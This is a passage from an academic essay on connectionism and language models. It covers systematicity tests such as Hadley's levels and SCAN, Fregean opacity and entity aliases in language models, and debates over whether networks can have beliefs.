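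Elman's network is better evidence than a designed tensor product that structure can emerge from training. But its training sentences came from a grammar that treats nouns alike whether they are subjects or objects. A network trained on a grammar in which "Mary" could only be a subject would presumably have learned that restriction instead. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that whatever systematicity the network has comes from its training data.

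Classical systems have a similar problem, however. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain why someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John" by assuming that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and that any noun phrase can go in either position. A programmer could just as easily write a grammar with one class of words for subjects and another for objects. That system would have constituents and rules, but it might represent the first sentence and be unable to represent the second. So the classical explanation also depends on minds having the right grammar, which itself needs explaining. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never treat the internal structure of noun phrases differently in subject and object position. This supports their claim that human language is systematic, but it doesn't show that a classical architecture is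 enough to explain why.

Learning could provide the missing explanation of systematicity in networks. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, points out that if learning counts as part of the architecture, a single change of weights can give a network several abilities at once. This raises the question of how far a network generalizes beyond its training examples.

### What the training left out

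In the 1990s, Robert Hadley proposed grading a network's systematicity by what appeared in its training data. Niklasson and Boden (1999) summarise his levels in *Content, Context and Connectionist Networks*.

| Level | What the network must handle | Example of a successful test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | New sentences in which every word is in a position it had in training | "The sofa is left of the desk", after training with the sofa on the left of other things |
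| Quasi | The same, with clauses inside clauses as well | "Ann says the sofa is left of the desk", under the same restriction |
| Strong | Words in positions they never had in training, including inside clauses | "The desk is left of the sofa", when the sofa had only ever been on the left |
| Semantic | The same as strong, with the right meaning for each word | The network also works out which thing is where |

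Hadley reviewed six models and concluded that their training had probably included every word in every position it could occupy. If so, none of them, including Elman's 1990 network, had shown more than the lower levels of systematicity. Phillips later argued that feedforward networks and several kinds of recurrent network, including Elman's, can't be strongly systematic if each word has its own input and output unit.

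Under the delta rule, each weight from an input unit changes in proportion to that unit's activation. If a network has an input unit for "sofa on the left", and the sofa never appears on the left in training, that unit's activation is always 0. Its weights therefore keep their random starting values, however much the network learns about sofas on the right. In a network that predicts the next word, training can even make generalization worse. If "John" never follows "Mary loves" in training, the target activation for the "John" output unit is 0 every time those words appear, and each correction lowers that unit's response to them.

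Overlapping patterns can help a network generalize. If training on other tasks has given "sofa" and "bed" similar patterns, what the network learns about beds on the left will partly apply to sofas. Lars Niklasson and van Gelder used this idea in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), which examined whether the earlier models had met the 1988 challenge. As Phillips describes their test, a network learned to turn encoded formulas like "if P then Q" into "not P or Q", and then did so correctly for formulas with a symbol, S, that had appeared nowhere in its training.

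Hadley called this a borderline case. The inputs marked each symbol's grammatical role, and training had covered every combination of the other symbols. The pattern for S also happened to lie between those for P and Q, but the weights that produced it were still random, so different initial weights might have put it somewhere else.

Phillips doubts that similarity could explain human systematicity even if such tests were cleaner. Someone who hears "John painted the chair red" can say what colour the chair is. She can do the same with "John painted the chair mango", although she knows mangoes as fruit. If the word is "aka", which is Japanese for red, an English speaker who has never heard it can still answer "aka". Appealing to familiar letters or sounds in the word just raises the same question about how people handle new combinations of letters. Phillips concludes that connectionists need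 networks that represent a relation independently of the things it relates, such as models related to tensor products.

### A new verb for "jump"

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a large test of this kind on more modern recurrent networks. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), they introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best overall network got 99.8% of the rest right.

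They then left commands out of the training set more selectively. One group of networks learned "jump" by itself, along with the full range of commands for other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The best of them got 1.2% right on "jump twice" and other new commands with "jump", whereas a person who learns a new verb can use it with "twice" straight away. Another group trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions, and the best of these networks got 20.8% right on commands that needed more. The networks were nearly perfect on the random test, which mostly required weak systematicity in Hadley's sense.

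In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training by giving a transformer a long series of small tasks. Each task gave words new meanings, shown in a few examples, and the network had to interpret new combinations of those words. Because the meanings changed from task to task, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn to use whatever meanings the examples supplied.

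Twenty-five people learned an invented language of this kind from 14 examples and answered 80.7% of new instructions correctly. The network scored 82.4%. It also handled SCAN's new verb, but still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

This partly meets the demand for a mechanism, because it identifies a kind of practice that makes a standard network systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that the researchers used a systematic grammar to write the tasks, so the training rewarded the ability in question. The result also doesn't show whether children get similar practice. The network's failure on longer answers shows that it had learned something narrower than a rule that applies at any length.

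### Language models and their hidden structure

Hadley's levels are hard to apply to a large language model because its training text contains common words in nearly every position. A model that correctly answers that the bed is to the right of the sofa may have been trained on many similar sentences. Researchers therefore have to invent words or control what the model learns in further training.

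*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) takes the second approach, using a set of sentences based on the transformations linguists use to relate sentence structures to each other. It reports that success on complex reasoning tasks correlates with the emergence of structural information during learning, but that fine-tuned models had only a limited ability to generate new combinations when tested. This suggests that a model can learn structural information without being able to use it freely. The result is weaker evidence about a model's abilities before fine-tuning, since narrow further training may teach it a narrow habit.

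Even perfect answers wouldn't show what is inside a system, just as a comprehension test couldn't distinguish Evans's two speakers. A room network with 930 fully trained "left of" units and one with tensor products could give identical answers about the 31 things. But if someone adds a footstool, the first network needs 62 new units, each trained separately, while the second needs one new pattern. Only the second has something like the common cause that Davies requires, because all its arrangements depend on the pattern for *left*.

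Wrong answers are also ambiguous. People fail to understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory rather than a lack of grammatical structure. A defender of networks can say the same about some network failures, such as those on long outputs. In both cases, this explanation needs independent support, such as evidence that performance improves with more time or somewhere to write things down.

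Intervening on a network's activity can help show whether its representations are systematic when its answers can't, but the obvious intervention could miss a tensor product. A researcher might subtract the matrix for *sofa left of bed* from the matrix for *bed left of sofa*, hoping to find a direction that swaps any two objects. With the patterns above, the difference has rows (0, −2) and (0, 2) and is specific to the sofa and the bed, so adding it to the matrix for a lamp and a desk wouldn't swap them. Reversing the signs in the second column swaps the objects in every pair.

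In a language model, the researcher would have to estimate such an operation from examples. She could use many pairs of objects to fit a linear map that turns the model's pattern for "The sofa is left of the bed" into its pattern for the reverse, and then apply the map to pairs she had left out. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, the direction for "the person mentioned first" kept working for new names and foods. This is some evidence that models have some states of this kind, but the direction might reflect only word order. The researcher should therefore include sentences such as "To the right of the sofa is the bed", which describe the same arrangement in different words, and check that the model's answers about both objects change together.

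## Whether content ascriptions to a network are opaque

A model that handles spatial relations well should represent an arrangement in the same way however a sentence describes it. But a person can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing. Someone may know Venus as both the morning star, seen before sunrise, and the evening star, seen after sunset, and learn something when an astronomer tells her that they are the same planet. If each name contributed only the planet to a sentence's meaning, "the morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star". Frege therefore held that a name has a sense as well as a reference. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his phrase for sense, "the mode of presentation". On his view, a name in a belief report stands for its sense, which is why substitution can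 make a true report false, as with the neighbour who is also a dentist.

Quine called a position in a sentence referentially opaque if replacing a term there with another term for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. In his example from 1956, Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes that he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a respectable grey-haired man at the beach and doesn't believe that he is a spy. Both men are Bernard Ortcutt. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" is true, but it becomes false if "the man at the beach" replaces "the man in the brown hat". Quine noticed a second reading, on which the report is about Ortcutt himself, however anyone describes him, and the substitution doesn't affect its truth. Philosophers call the opaque reading *de dicto* and the other one *de re*.

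Opacity can arise without any difference inside the thing described. Another of Quine's examples, "Giorgione was so called because of his size", is true but becomes false if one replaces "Giorgione" with the painter's other name, "Barbarelli", because "so called" refers back to whichever name the sentence uses. "The network represents that the room has an oven" contains a "that" clause, so it may resist substitution merely because belief reports do. To justify that resistance, one has to find something in the network that fits one description and not the other.

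### Properties that happen to coincide

Information can provide some of this opacity without any thinker. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is F only if the signal makes this certain, through lawful connections and not luck. Suppose that every blue house in a street happens to have a cellar. A colour photograph of one of them carries the information that the house is blue, but not that it has a cellar, since a blue house without a cellar would have produced the same photograph. "Carries the information that" therefore resists substitution too, at least between properties that merely coincide.

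Dretske recognised that belief is more finely divided than information. If a law of nature ties F to G, a signal that carries the information that something is F also carries the information that it is G. But a person can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O. Information also cannot separate the morning star from the evening star, just as the doorbell could not separate the neighbour from the dentist.

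### The stove and the oven

Suppose that each of the 80 room descriptions includes both a stove and an oven or neither, and that the program training the room network always withholds the two together. Their input units then have the same value on every presentation. Under the delta rule, the weights from the two inputs to any hidden unit therefore always change by the same amount. In the training step worked through earlier, the weight from the oven input rose by 0.029, and the weight from the stove input would have risen by 0.029 as well. The starting weights and the final totals here are invented:

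| Stage | Weight from oven | Weight from stove | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.200 | −0.100 | 0.300 |
| After that one step | 0.229 | −0.071 | 0.300 |
| End of training | 1.700 | 1.400 | 0.300 |

After training, "oven" alone gives this hidden unit a slightly larger input than "stove" alone. A researcher might take the resulting difference between the hidden patterns as a sign of two contents, but all of it comes from the random numbers at the start, and another start could have reversed it. (If the program withheld the two items independently, the network would sometimes see an oven without information about the stove. The correct completion would still be the same either way, so training would tend to make their effects more alike.)

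The 1986 network shows this more clearly because its weights come from counts, with no random start. The counts for "stove" and "oven" with any third descriptor would be identical, and so would the two units' biases. If 16 rooms had both items, the weight between the units would be about 21.2, given the minimum probability of 0.00001. Swapping the units' labels would leave the network unchanged.

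The "oven" and "stove" inputs both push the trained network towards the same hidden state. That state helped to complete rooms with ovens exactly as often as rooms with stoves, so its history doesn't favor *oven* over *stove* as its content. Dretske's criterion does distinguish the input units, since the person who said yes to "oven" would presumably have said no for a room with only a stove. But the hidden state carries at most the information that the room has an oven or a stove, so the distinction is lost one layer later. Any reason to say that the hidden layer represents an oven is therefore equally a reason to say that it represents a stove.

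### Rooms with only one of them

We now add some bedsits that have a stove but no oven, and some staff rooms that have an oven but no stove. For one of these bedsits, the stove input is 1 and the oven input is −1, so the same training step raises the weight from the stove by 0.029 and lowers the weight from the oven by the same amount. The difference between the weights now depends on the data. It is also useful for prediction, because in these rooms a stove without an oven predicts a bed, and an oven without a stove predicts a desk.

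Finding that the hidden patterns differ would still not be enough. A researcher could take several descriptions of kitchens, switch only the stove input from 1 to −1, and average the resulting changes in the hidden pattern to get a stove direction. Doing the same with the oven input would give an oven direction. She would then apply one of these average changes directly to the hidden pattern of a kitchen she hadn't used, leaving its inputs unchanged.

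| Change to the hidden pattern | Result if one content covers both | Result if there are two contents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the stove | Stove and oven outputs both fall | Stove output falls, oven output stays, desk becomes more likely |
| Remove the oven | Stove and oven outputs both fall | Oven output falls, stove output stays, bed becomes more likely |

The pattern in the right-hand column should recur in networks trained from different random initial weights. A difference left over from the initial weights would vary between networks.

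### Different things and different ways of thinking

Even a clear result would not make this a Frege case, which requires two ways of thinking of the same object. Stoves and ovens are different things, and a room can have one without the other, so someone who tells them apart needs only a content for each.

Adding a second word for televisions would not be enough to create a Frege case. Suppose that the people describing the rooms said "television" for a set in a living room and "telly" for one in a bedroom, and that each word had its own input unit. The network would learn to associate "television" with a sofa and "telly" with a bed, and the hidden patterns would differ. But it may only have learned to distinguish living-room televisions from bedroom ones, which are different things. A Frege case requires a system that can represent one particular set in two ways, accept something about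 it under one while doubting it under the other, and discover that both represent the same set. The room network completes one description at a time and has no state that could represent that discovery.

Shea concedes that the contents he assigns to clusters remain at the level of reference. He compares two people with different concepts of the same planet, one connected to the concept of morning and the other to the concept of evening. To think that the planet rises in the morning, the first person has to activate both their planet concept and the concept of morning. In a network, activity in one cluster does not activate another, and clusters can't acquire new connections that record facts. They therefore lack the associations that give rise to the classic Frege cases.

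Shea attributes to Tiffany the proposal that the missing level lies in the arrangement of the clusters. Calvo Garzón similarly compared differences in arrangement to the different ways a dog breeder and someone without a dog think of dogs. Shea replies that the arrangement, unlike the belief that a planet rises in the morning, is not a claim about the world, though he leaves open whether comparing arrangements could be useful. The proposal also seems to address the wrong difference, because Frege's puzzle arises within a single thinker, while arrangements mainly distinguish one network from another.

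How serious the concession is depends on one's view of sense. Ruth Millikan denies that anything psychologically real corresponds to sense, so she would not object to a theory that omits it. Gabriel Segal holds that psychological explanation needs only the level of sense, so for him the theory would leave out nearly everything that matters.

Richer inferential roles could supply some of what is missing. If what follows from a state is part of its content, as Lormand holds, two states for one planet can differ in content because one leads to *morning* and the other to *evening*. Such a view makes contents depend on one another, but Shea mentions a way to limit this. The sense of a person's concept of dogs could depend on her linking it to hairiness, but not on what else she thinks is hairy. He adds that few philosophers take this route, because most follow Frege in holding that sense determines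 reference.

Different associations would still not be enough, since the words "television" and "telly" also differed in their associations. The system must also be able to reason from an identity. From "the morning star is the evening star" and "the morning star is a planet", a thinker concludes that the evening star is a planet, and the same inference works for any pair of names. In Shea's later terms, this step is non-content-specific, and neither room network can take such steps. A system could have something much closer to Fregean sense if it kept separate states for two names, attached facts to each, and combined those facts when it learned that the names referred to the same thing. Language models are the obvious candidates, since a user can state an identity in the prompt.

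### One entity under two names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia's redirect pages to collect alternative names for people and things. They asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, varying the name used in each question. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It gave the wrong sport for José García Castro, but the right one when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. In a preliminary test on another set of questions, 23.7% of pairs of questions that differed only in the name used produced one right and one wrong answer.

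The details of these errors don't fit Frege very well, though they look like failures to realise that two names belong to one person. Models also changed their answers when names were misspelled. Pythia-12B identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but Stan Covaleski as an actor, and nobody would say that a wrong vowel gives us a new way of thinking of him. Perhaps the model had no information attached to the misspelled name and guessed. Ralph has a definite opinion of Ortcutt under each description, unlike a person who guesses wrongly about a stranger called Jack Back.

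The names are not wholly separate, either. Nishida and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on questions that used an entity's standard name. They compared its accuracy with how often the training text mentioned the entity under any name and how often it used the standard name. Accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the first count, controlling for the second, and −0.009 with the second, controlling for the first. So mentions under other names seem to help. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that the form of a mention, such as "Donald Trump" or "the 47th president", affects how models learn facts about the person. Both findings are about what models learn and answer, so they don't show whether two names for the same entity produce one internal state or two.

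*Knowledge editing*, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, comes closer to testing this. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) includes a test called subject aliasing. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for instance, Prince Roger Nelson should acquire the same sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports this test for 100 edits. The change carried over to the alias every time with the paper's own editing method and with AlphaEdit, but only 13.1% of the time with a third method, MEMIT.

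The perfect scores suggest that both names give access to the same stored fact, which would count against separate ways of representing the person, at least for that fact. The low score is weak evidence of the opposite, because MEMIT also scored only 0.074 on preserving knowledge that the edit should have left alone, so it may have damaged the model. The perfect scores don't prove that the model treats the names as names of one person. "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the word "Prince", and in such cases the shared word might be enough to produce the score. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), edits also spread between facts that a model stores in similar parameters, even when the facts are logically unrelated or contradict each other. Pairs like Guetta and Jack Back, which share no words, would be a better test.

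*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) applies Frege more directly. It treats translations and paraphrases as possible changes of sense and checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across them. Consistency is reasonable to want from a model that represents two expressions as having the same meaning, but it can't establish opacity, because a system with only one way of representing each thing would be perfectly consistent.

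### Reports about other people's beliefs

Other experiments concern sentences about belief. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, 2022) used pairs of sentences that differed only in how they referred to something. If "he speaks Lao" is true, so is "he speaks the official language of Laos", and vice versa. But "she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true when "she wants to meet the first person in space" is false, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space. Wu and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of pair from the activity patterns of GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, two early language models.

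The probe scored 100%, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs like "wants". To test this, the researchers joined the clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the wording in only one of them. Every pair now contained both kinds of verb, and the label depended on which clause had changed. Accuracy fell to about chance, 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. Compared directly, without a probe, the patterns for interchangeable sentences were also no more alike than the patterns for the others.

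Wu and colleagues connect this failure to a proof that a compositional language with opaque positions can't give every expression the same denotation in every context. They also trained a small GPT-2-style model on an artificial logical language and tested whether a probe could detect when two formulas had the same truth value. The probe was right 98.8% of the time when symbols had fixed values and 79.9% when some values depended on context.

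Other early tests found similar problems. In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), all the models tested accepted replacing "the capital of Spain" with "Madrid" in a report of what Maria thinks, even though the new report had her thinking that Madrid was not always Madrid. The paper concludes that language models will always fail on many such inferences, but a few examples are too little evidence for that. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) reports that models had particular difficulty with *de re* readings, which allow substitution, so refusing every substitution would also be a mistake. These results are too old to describe current systems. More recent benchmarks cover related abilities, and *CogToM* (2026) has a category for false beliefs about what something is, as when an object looks like something else.

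Passing all of these tests would show that a model understands belief reports, not that its own states are opaque. A model could correctly say that Lois Lane doesn't believe Clark Kent can fly, because so many stories depend on her ignorance, even if its own states for "Clark Kent" and "Superman" give access to the same facts. A model could also have separate states for "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" but fail at questions about what Lois believes.

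To test the model's own states, researchers could choose a real but obscure person who has a pen name, and train a model on texts that give some facts under one name and different facts under the other. Before the model learns that both names belong to one person, changing its state for the pen name should alter its answers about the facts given under that name, but not its answers about the other facts. The researchers would then add a sentence saying that the two names belong to one person. Suppose the model then combined the facts under both names, but didn't do so after a control sentence saying that the two were friends. That would be a good reason to ascribe a fact to the model under one name, but not under the other, until it learned of the identity.

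## Whether a network can be said to believe anything

Even if K means *kitchen*, the trained room network doesn't necessarily believe that the room is a kitchen when it receives "oven" and goes into K. A person can represent a room as a kitchen while wondering whether it is one, imagining that it is, or planning to turn it into one. She believes it only if she takes it to be true, which normally means that she acts on it, draws conclusions from it and gives it up when the evidence goes against it. The network, by contrast, goes into K in the same way whether the description comes from a real kitchen or, like the 80 descriptions in the training data, from someone imagining one.

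Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes attitudes that are currently active from those a person has even when asleep. When a woman looks at a room and judges that it is a kitchen, her judgement is active, or occurrent. Her belief that kitchens have sinks is dispositional, because she has it even when she isn't thinking about it. Chalmers says that a neural network's activity would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones. K is therefore a candidate for the judgement that this room is a kitchen. A belief that kitchens have sinks would have to be in the weights, and the best-known argument against connectionist beliefs is about dispositional beliefs.

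### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, treat everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology. Like any theory, it could turn out to be false, and the things it mentions might not exist. They take it to make three claims about beliefs, which they call propositional modularity:

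1. Beliefs have contents, and general laws hold in terms of those contents. For example, people who believe that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then learn that there is snow, typically come to believe that the train will be late.
2. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose a single one. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
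3. Particular beliefs cause particular inferences and actions. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running. Either belief would show that the butler is lying, since he says he stayed at the hotel and came back on the train. Clouseau may have used one belief or both, and folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which.

Older models of memory fit this description. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, so a programmer can delete one node and leave the rest, or check which were active during a search.

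Ramsey and colleagues trained a connectionist network, Network A, to judge ten true and six false propositions about dogs, cats and fish. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs coded the animal, and the other eight coded what the animal was said to have. They trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B in the same way, with one extra proposition.

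| Proposition | Input code | Part in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | Trained as true in both networks |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | Trained as false in both networks |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 00111100 | Left out of training; Network A accepted it |
| Cats have scales | 11001100 00110000 | Left out of training; Network A rejected it |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 11001000 | Trained as true in Network B only |

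Network A has 73 weights and biases. Eight inputs are on for "Dogs have fur", so 41 of these numbers affect the answer, and 33 of those also affect the answer to "Cats have fur". No part of the network stores one proposition without the other. Network B, which also stores a proposition about fish, differs from Network A in many places, and no part of it is that added proposition. Ramsey and colleagues also see no feature of the weights and units that is shared by all networks accepting "Dogs have fur" and could appear in a scientific law. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer.

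Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like these networks, nothing in our heads is discrete enough to be a belief, and so there are no beliefs. The argument covers only networks that distribute their stored information widely, whose individual hidden units have no clear meaning, and whose makers offer them as accounts of thinking itself and not of the hardware that implements it. Ramsey and colleagues don't claim that memory does work like this, and they point out that someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same argument to reject these networks as models of human memory.

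The argument does not apply to the 1986 room network, because its units have assigned meanings. Ramsey and colleagues allow that in such a network a strong positive weight between two units might represent a proposition, in this case that a room with an oven also has a sink.

One could also accept the condition and say that beliefs exist but aren't what we supposed. Nobody concluded that there were no planets when Copernicus overturned Ptolemy's astronomy, whereas chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs are like phlogiston, because the states of their networks seem too different from beliefs to be beliefs under another description, though they admit that this is a judgement call.

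### What counts as a separate belief

Two networks can have different weights and still group their inputs alike, as Laakso and Cottrell's colour-sorting networks show. Clark (1990), in *Connectionist minds*, appealed to cluster analysis of hidden units to argue that such networks can share a property that a list of weights doesn't reveal.

But clusters consist of activity patterns, and Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected the idea that beliefs are activity patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while a network has only one activity pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives. This is a good objection to treating clusters as standing beliefs, but it doesn't apply to K, which would be a judgement about the room being described. Even so, the room network differs from a person who leaves a kitchen and still believes it was one, because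 the network keeps no record of the rooms it has completed.

A standing belief would have to be a property of the weights. Smolensky argued that belief is a higher-level property of this kind, belonging to the whole network. An invented network shows how precise such a property can be. It has three input units and one output unit, which accepts a proposition if its net input is above 1.

| Proposition | Input code | Net input with weights 1, 1, 1 | Net input with weights 0, 2, 0 |
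|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |

Going from the first set of weights to the second changes all three weights, but R is the only thing the network stops accepting. If the things it accepts are beliefs, it has lost exactly one, although no single weight stored R. All networks of this design that accept R also share the property that their first and third weights add up to more than 1. Each time the delta rule corrects the network for rejecting R, it raises both of those weights. This gives a simple law of the kind folk psychology uses, that a network trained on R often enough comes to accept it.

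In a network with hidden units, the condition for accepting a proposition is far more complicated, and stating it may add little beyond the fact that the network answers "true". Stored propositions are also rarely as separable as those in the small network. If that network had a fourth proposition with the code 1, 1, 1, the same change of weights would have lowered that proposition's net input from 3 to 2. Facts stored in language models seem only partly separable, since editing one can affect others.

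Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one distributed representation can be added or deleted. Her main, more general objection is to the inference Ramsey and colleagues draw from the lack of a separate part for each proposition. They conclude that no representation of a particular proposition causes anything, but this assumes, without argument, that a cause must be a separate part. Egan adds that a cause in one science need not be a significant kind of thing in a lower-level science. Her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is unfortunate because the mutation is a single changed letter of DNA. A traffic jam is a better example, since it makes people late although traffic jams do not appear in any law of physics.

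Egan also doubts that folk psychology includes any claim about how the brain organises beliefs. Children can ascribe beliefs by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have views about what beliefs are made of. On her minimalist reading, folk psychology includes only the claims that beliefs have contents and are internal causes of what people do, and the rest is a matter for science. For the same reason, she rejects Davies's conclusion that anyone who has a concept has a single mechanism behind every inference that uses it.

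Her reply leaves open how anyone could tell which of Clouseau's beliefs was active. Clark had already proposed a test, which Stich describes and criticises in *Do True Believers Exist?*. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help wouldn't have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but would have called without the belief that cats have fur. Stich replies that the test can fail for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train, but would have remembered the closed hotel if he hadn't known about the train. He would have reached the same conclusion without the belief about the train, so the test wrongly implies that this belief played no part.

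Tracing which state was active can work better than asking what would have happened without it. In the earlier example where an oven and a toaster excite separate hidden units, either unit can turn on the sink output by itself, but a record of the hidden activity shows which one was on. This method requires separate routes, which two beliefs stored across the same weights may not have.

Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that Ramsey and colleagues require beliefs to be more separate than folk psychology does. A belief explains an action only against a background of other beliefs, desires and skills, and a large enough change in that background would alter the belief's content and effects. Beliefs are therefore only moderately discrete. The same could be true of states in a network that has distinct modules and can store most new information with small adjustments.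 In a classical system, by contrast, adding a sentence-like symbol leaves all the others unchanged, which Corbí considers a worse match for beliefs.

Corbí connects beliefs with networks through levels of description, which differ in the kinds of state they describe. One level describes beliefs and another describes weights and activity, and a theory of cognition can use both if they are systematically correlated. The lower level doesn't have to contain parts that correspond to the parts of a belief. Corbí gives reasons to think that such a correlation is possible, but he doesn't produce one. His way of telling active beliefs from passive ones assumes that someone has already found the pattern of connections that encodes each belief, which Ramsey and colleagues say no one can do.

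Stich came to doubt the last step of the argument he had made with Ramsey and Garon. That step, from "folk psychology says many false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If it refers only to something that fits nearly everything folk psychology says, a few mistakes are enough to show that beliefs don't exist, but similar mistakes would also rule out the objects of almost every current theory. If it refers to whatever people were talking about all along, however wrong they were, it is hard to see how any discovery could show that beliefs don't exist. Stich came to suspect that no correct theory of reference settles such cases, so that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, expects cognitive science to introduce very different kinds of representation but denies that this is an argument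 against folk psychology.

### Belief as a predictive pattern

According to Dennett's intentional stance, these internal details don't decide whether a system has beliefs. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the predictions are reliable and capture a pattern we would otherwise miss, the system has those beliefs. As Stich notes, on a view like this, nothing we discover about an organism's mechanisms could show that it lacks beliefs, provided it behaves in the right way.

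If the test for belief is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps predict its behavior, the room network passes easily. Someone who assumes that it believes the room is a kitchen and wants to describe the room fully can predict that it will fill in a sink, a refrigerator and a cupboard, without knowing anything about its weights. The same assumption predicts its mistake about the living room with a sink.

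But then too many things seem to count as having beliefs. A table that lists a completion for each partial description would support the same predictions. We could also predict that a lectern will stay put by assuming that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the best place. Dennett, who raised the lectern example, answered that attributing this belief lets us predict nothing we couldn't already predict. His answer also counts somewhat against the room network, because "it fills in whatever usually goes with the things listed" predicts the outputs about as well without mentioning beliefs.

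Dennett could say that belief is a matter of degree, and that ascribing beliefs becomes more useful as behaviour becomes more varied. The room network can only fill in 40 descriptors, whereas a woman who believes that a room is a kitchen may cook in it, keep a toddler out of it or offer less for the flat, depending on what else she believes and wants.

Even very rich behaviour may not be enough for belief. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martian scientists remotely control its movements and speech. Ascribing beliefs to the robot would predict its behaviour very well, but no beliefs of its own cause that behaviour. K does better as a cause if changing it changes what the network fills in. But the folk psychological laws Egan lists connect beliefs with one another and with desires, which the network lacks. For example, someone who wants something and believes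 that only one action will bring it about will usually take that action.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for evidence about both internal states and behaviour. Economists can measure how likely someone thinks an event is by offering bets on it, but a language model can't receive a payout. Researchers can, however, read and change a model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning that the model marks sentences as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. In the table, the accuracy figures are experimental results and the other cases are illustrations.

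| Standard | A case that meets it | A case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are high for settled truths such as "Paris is in France" and low for settled falsehoods | A probe scores over 80% on common facts, but only 40–60% once the test includes negated sentences |
| Coherence | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get high readings |
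| Uniformity | One direction separates true from false sentences about both cities and plants | The direction for plants is almost perpendicular to the direction for cities |
| Use | Pushing "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push leaves the model's advice unchanged |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. The test sentences must have settled truth values that the model should know, which excludes much of philosophy and economics. A system trained on lies could have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that reasonableness might be the better standard in theory, but choose accuracy because it is much easier to test.

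Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Accuracy and coherence together may not be enough to distinguish "true" from "true and easy to check", since the two would give much the same readings on most practical sets of sentences.

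Uniformity, meaning a single representation of belief across subjects, would let researchers read a model's beliefs even where they don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. Use is hard to test because the effects of a belief depend on what the system is trying to do, and true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform.

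The truth directions in current language models do well on accuracy but meet the other standards unevenly. They fail on negation in early layers, and steering along the most general direction gives poor results.

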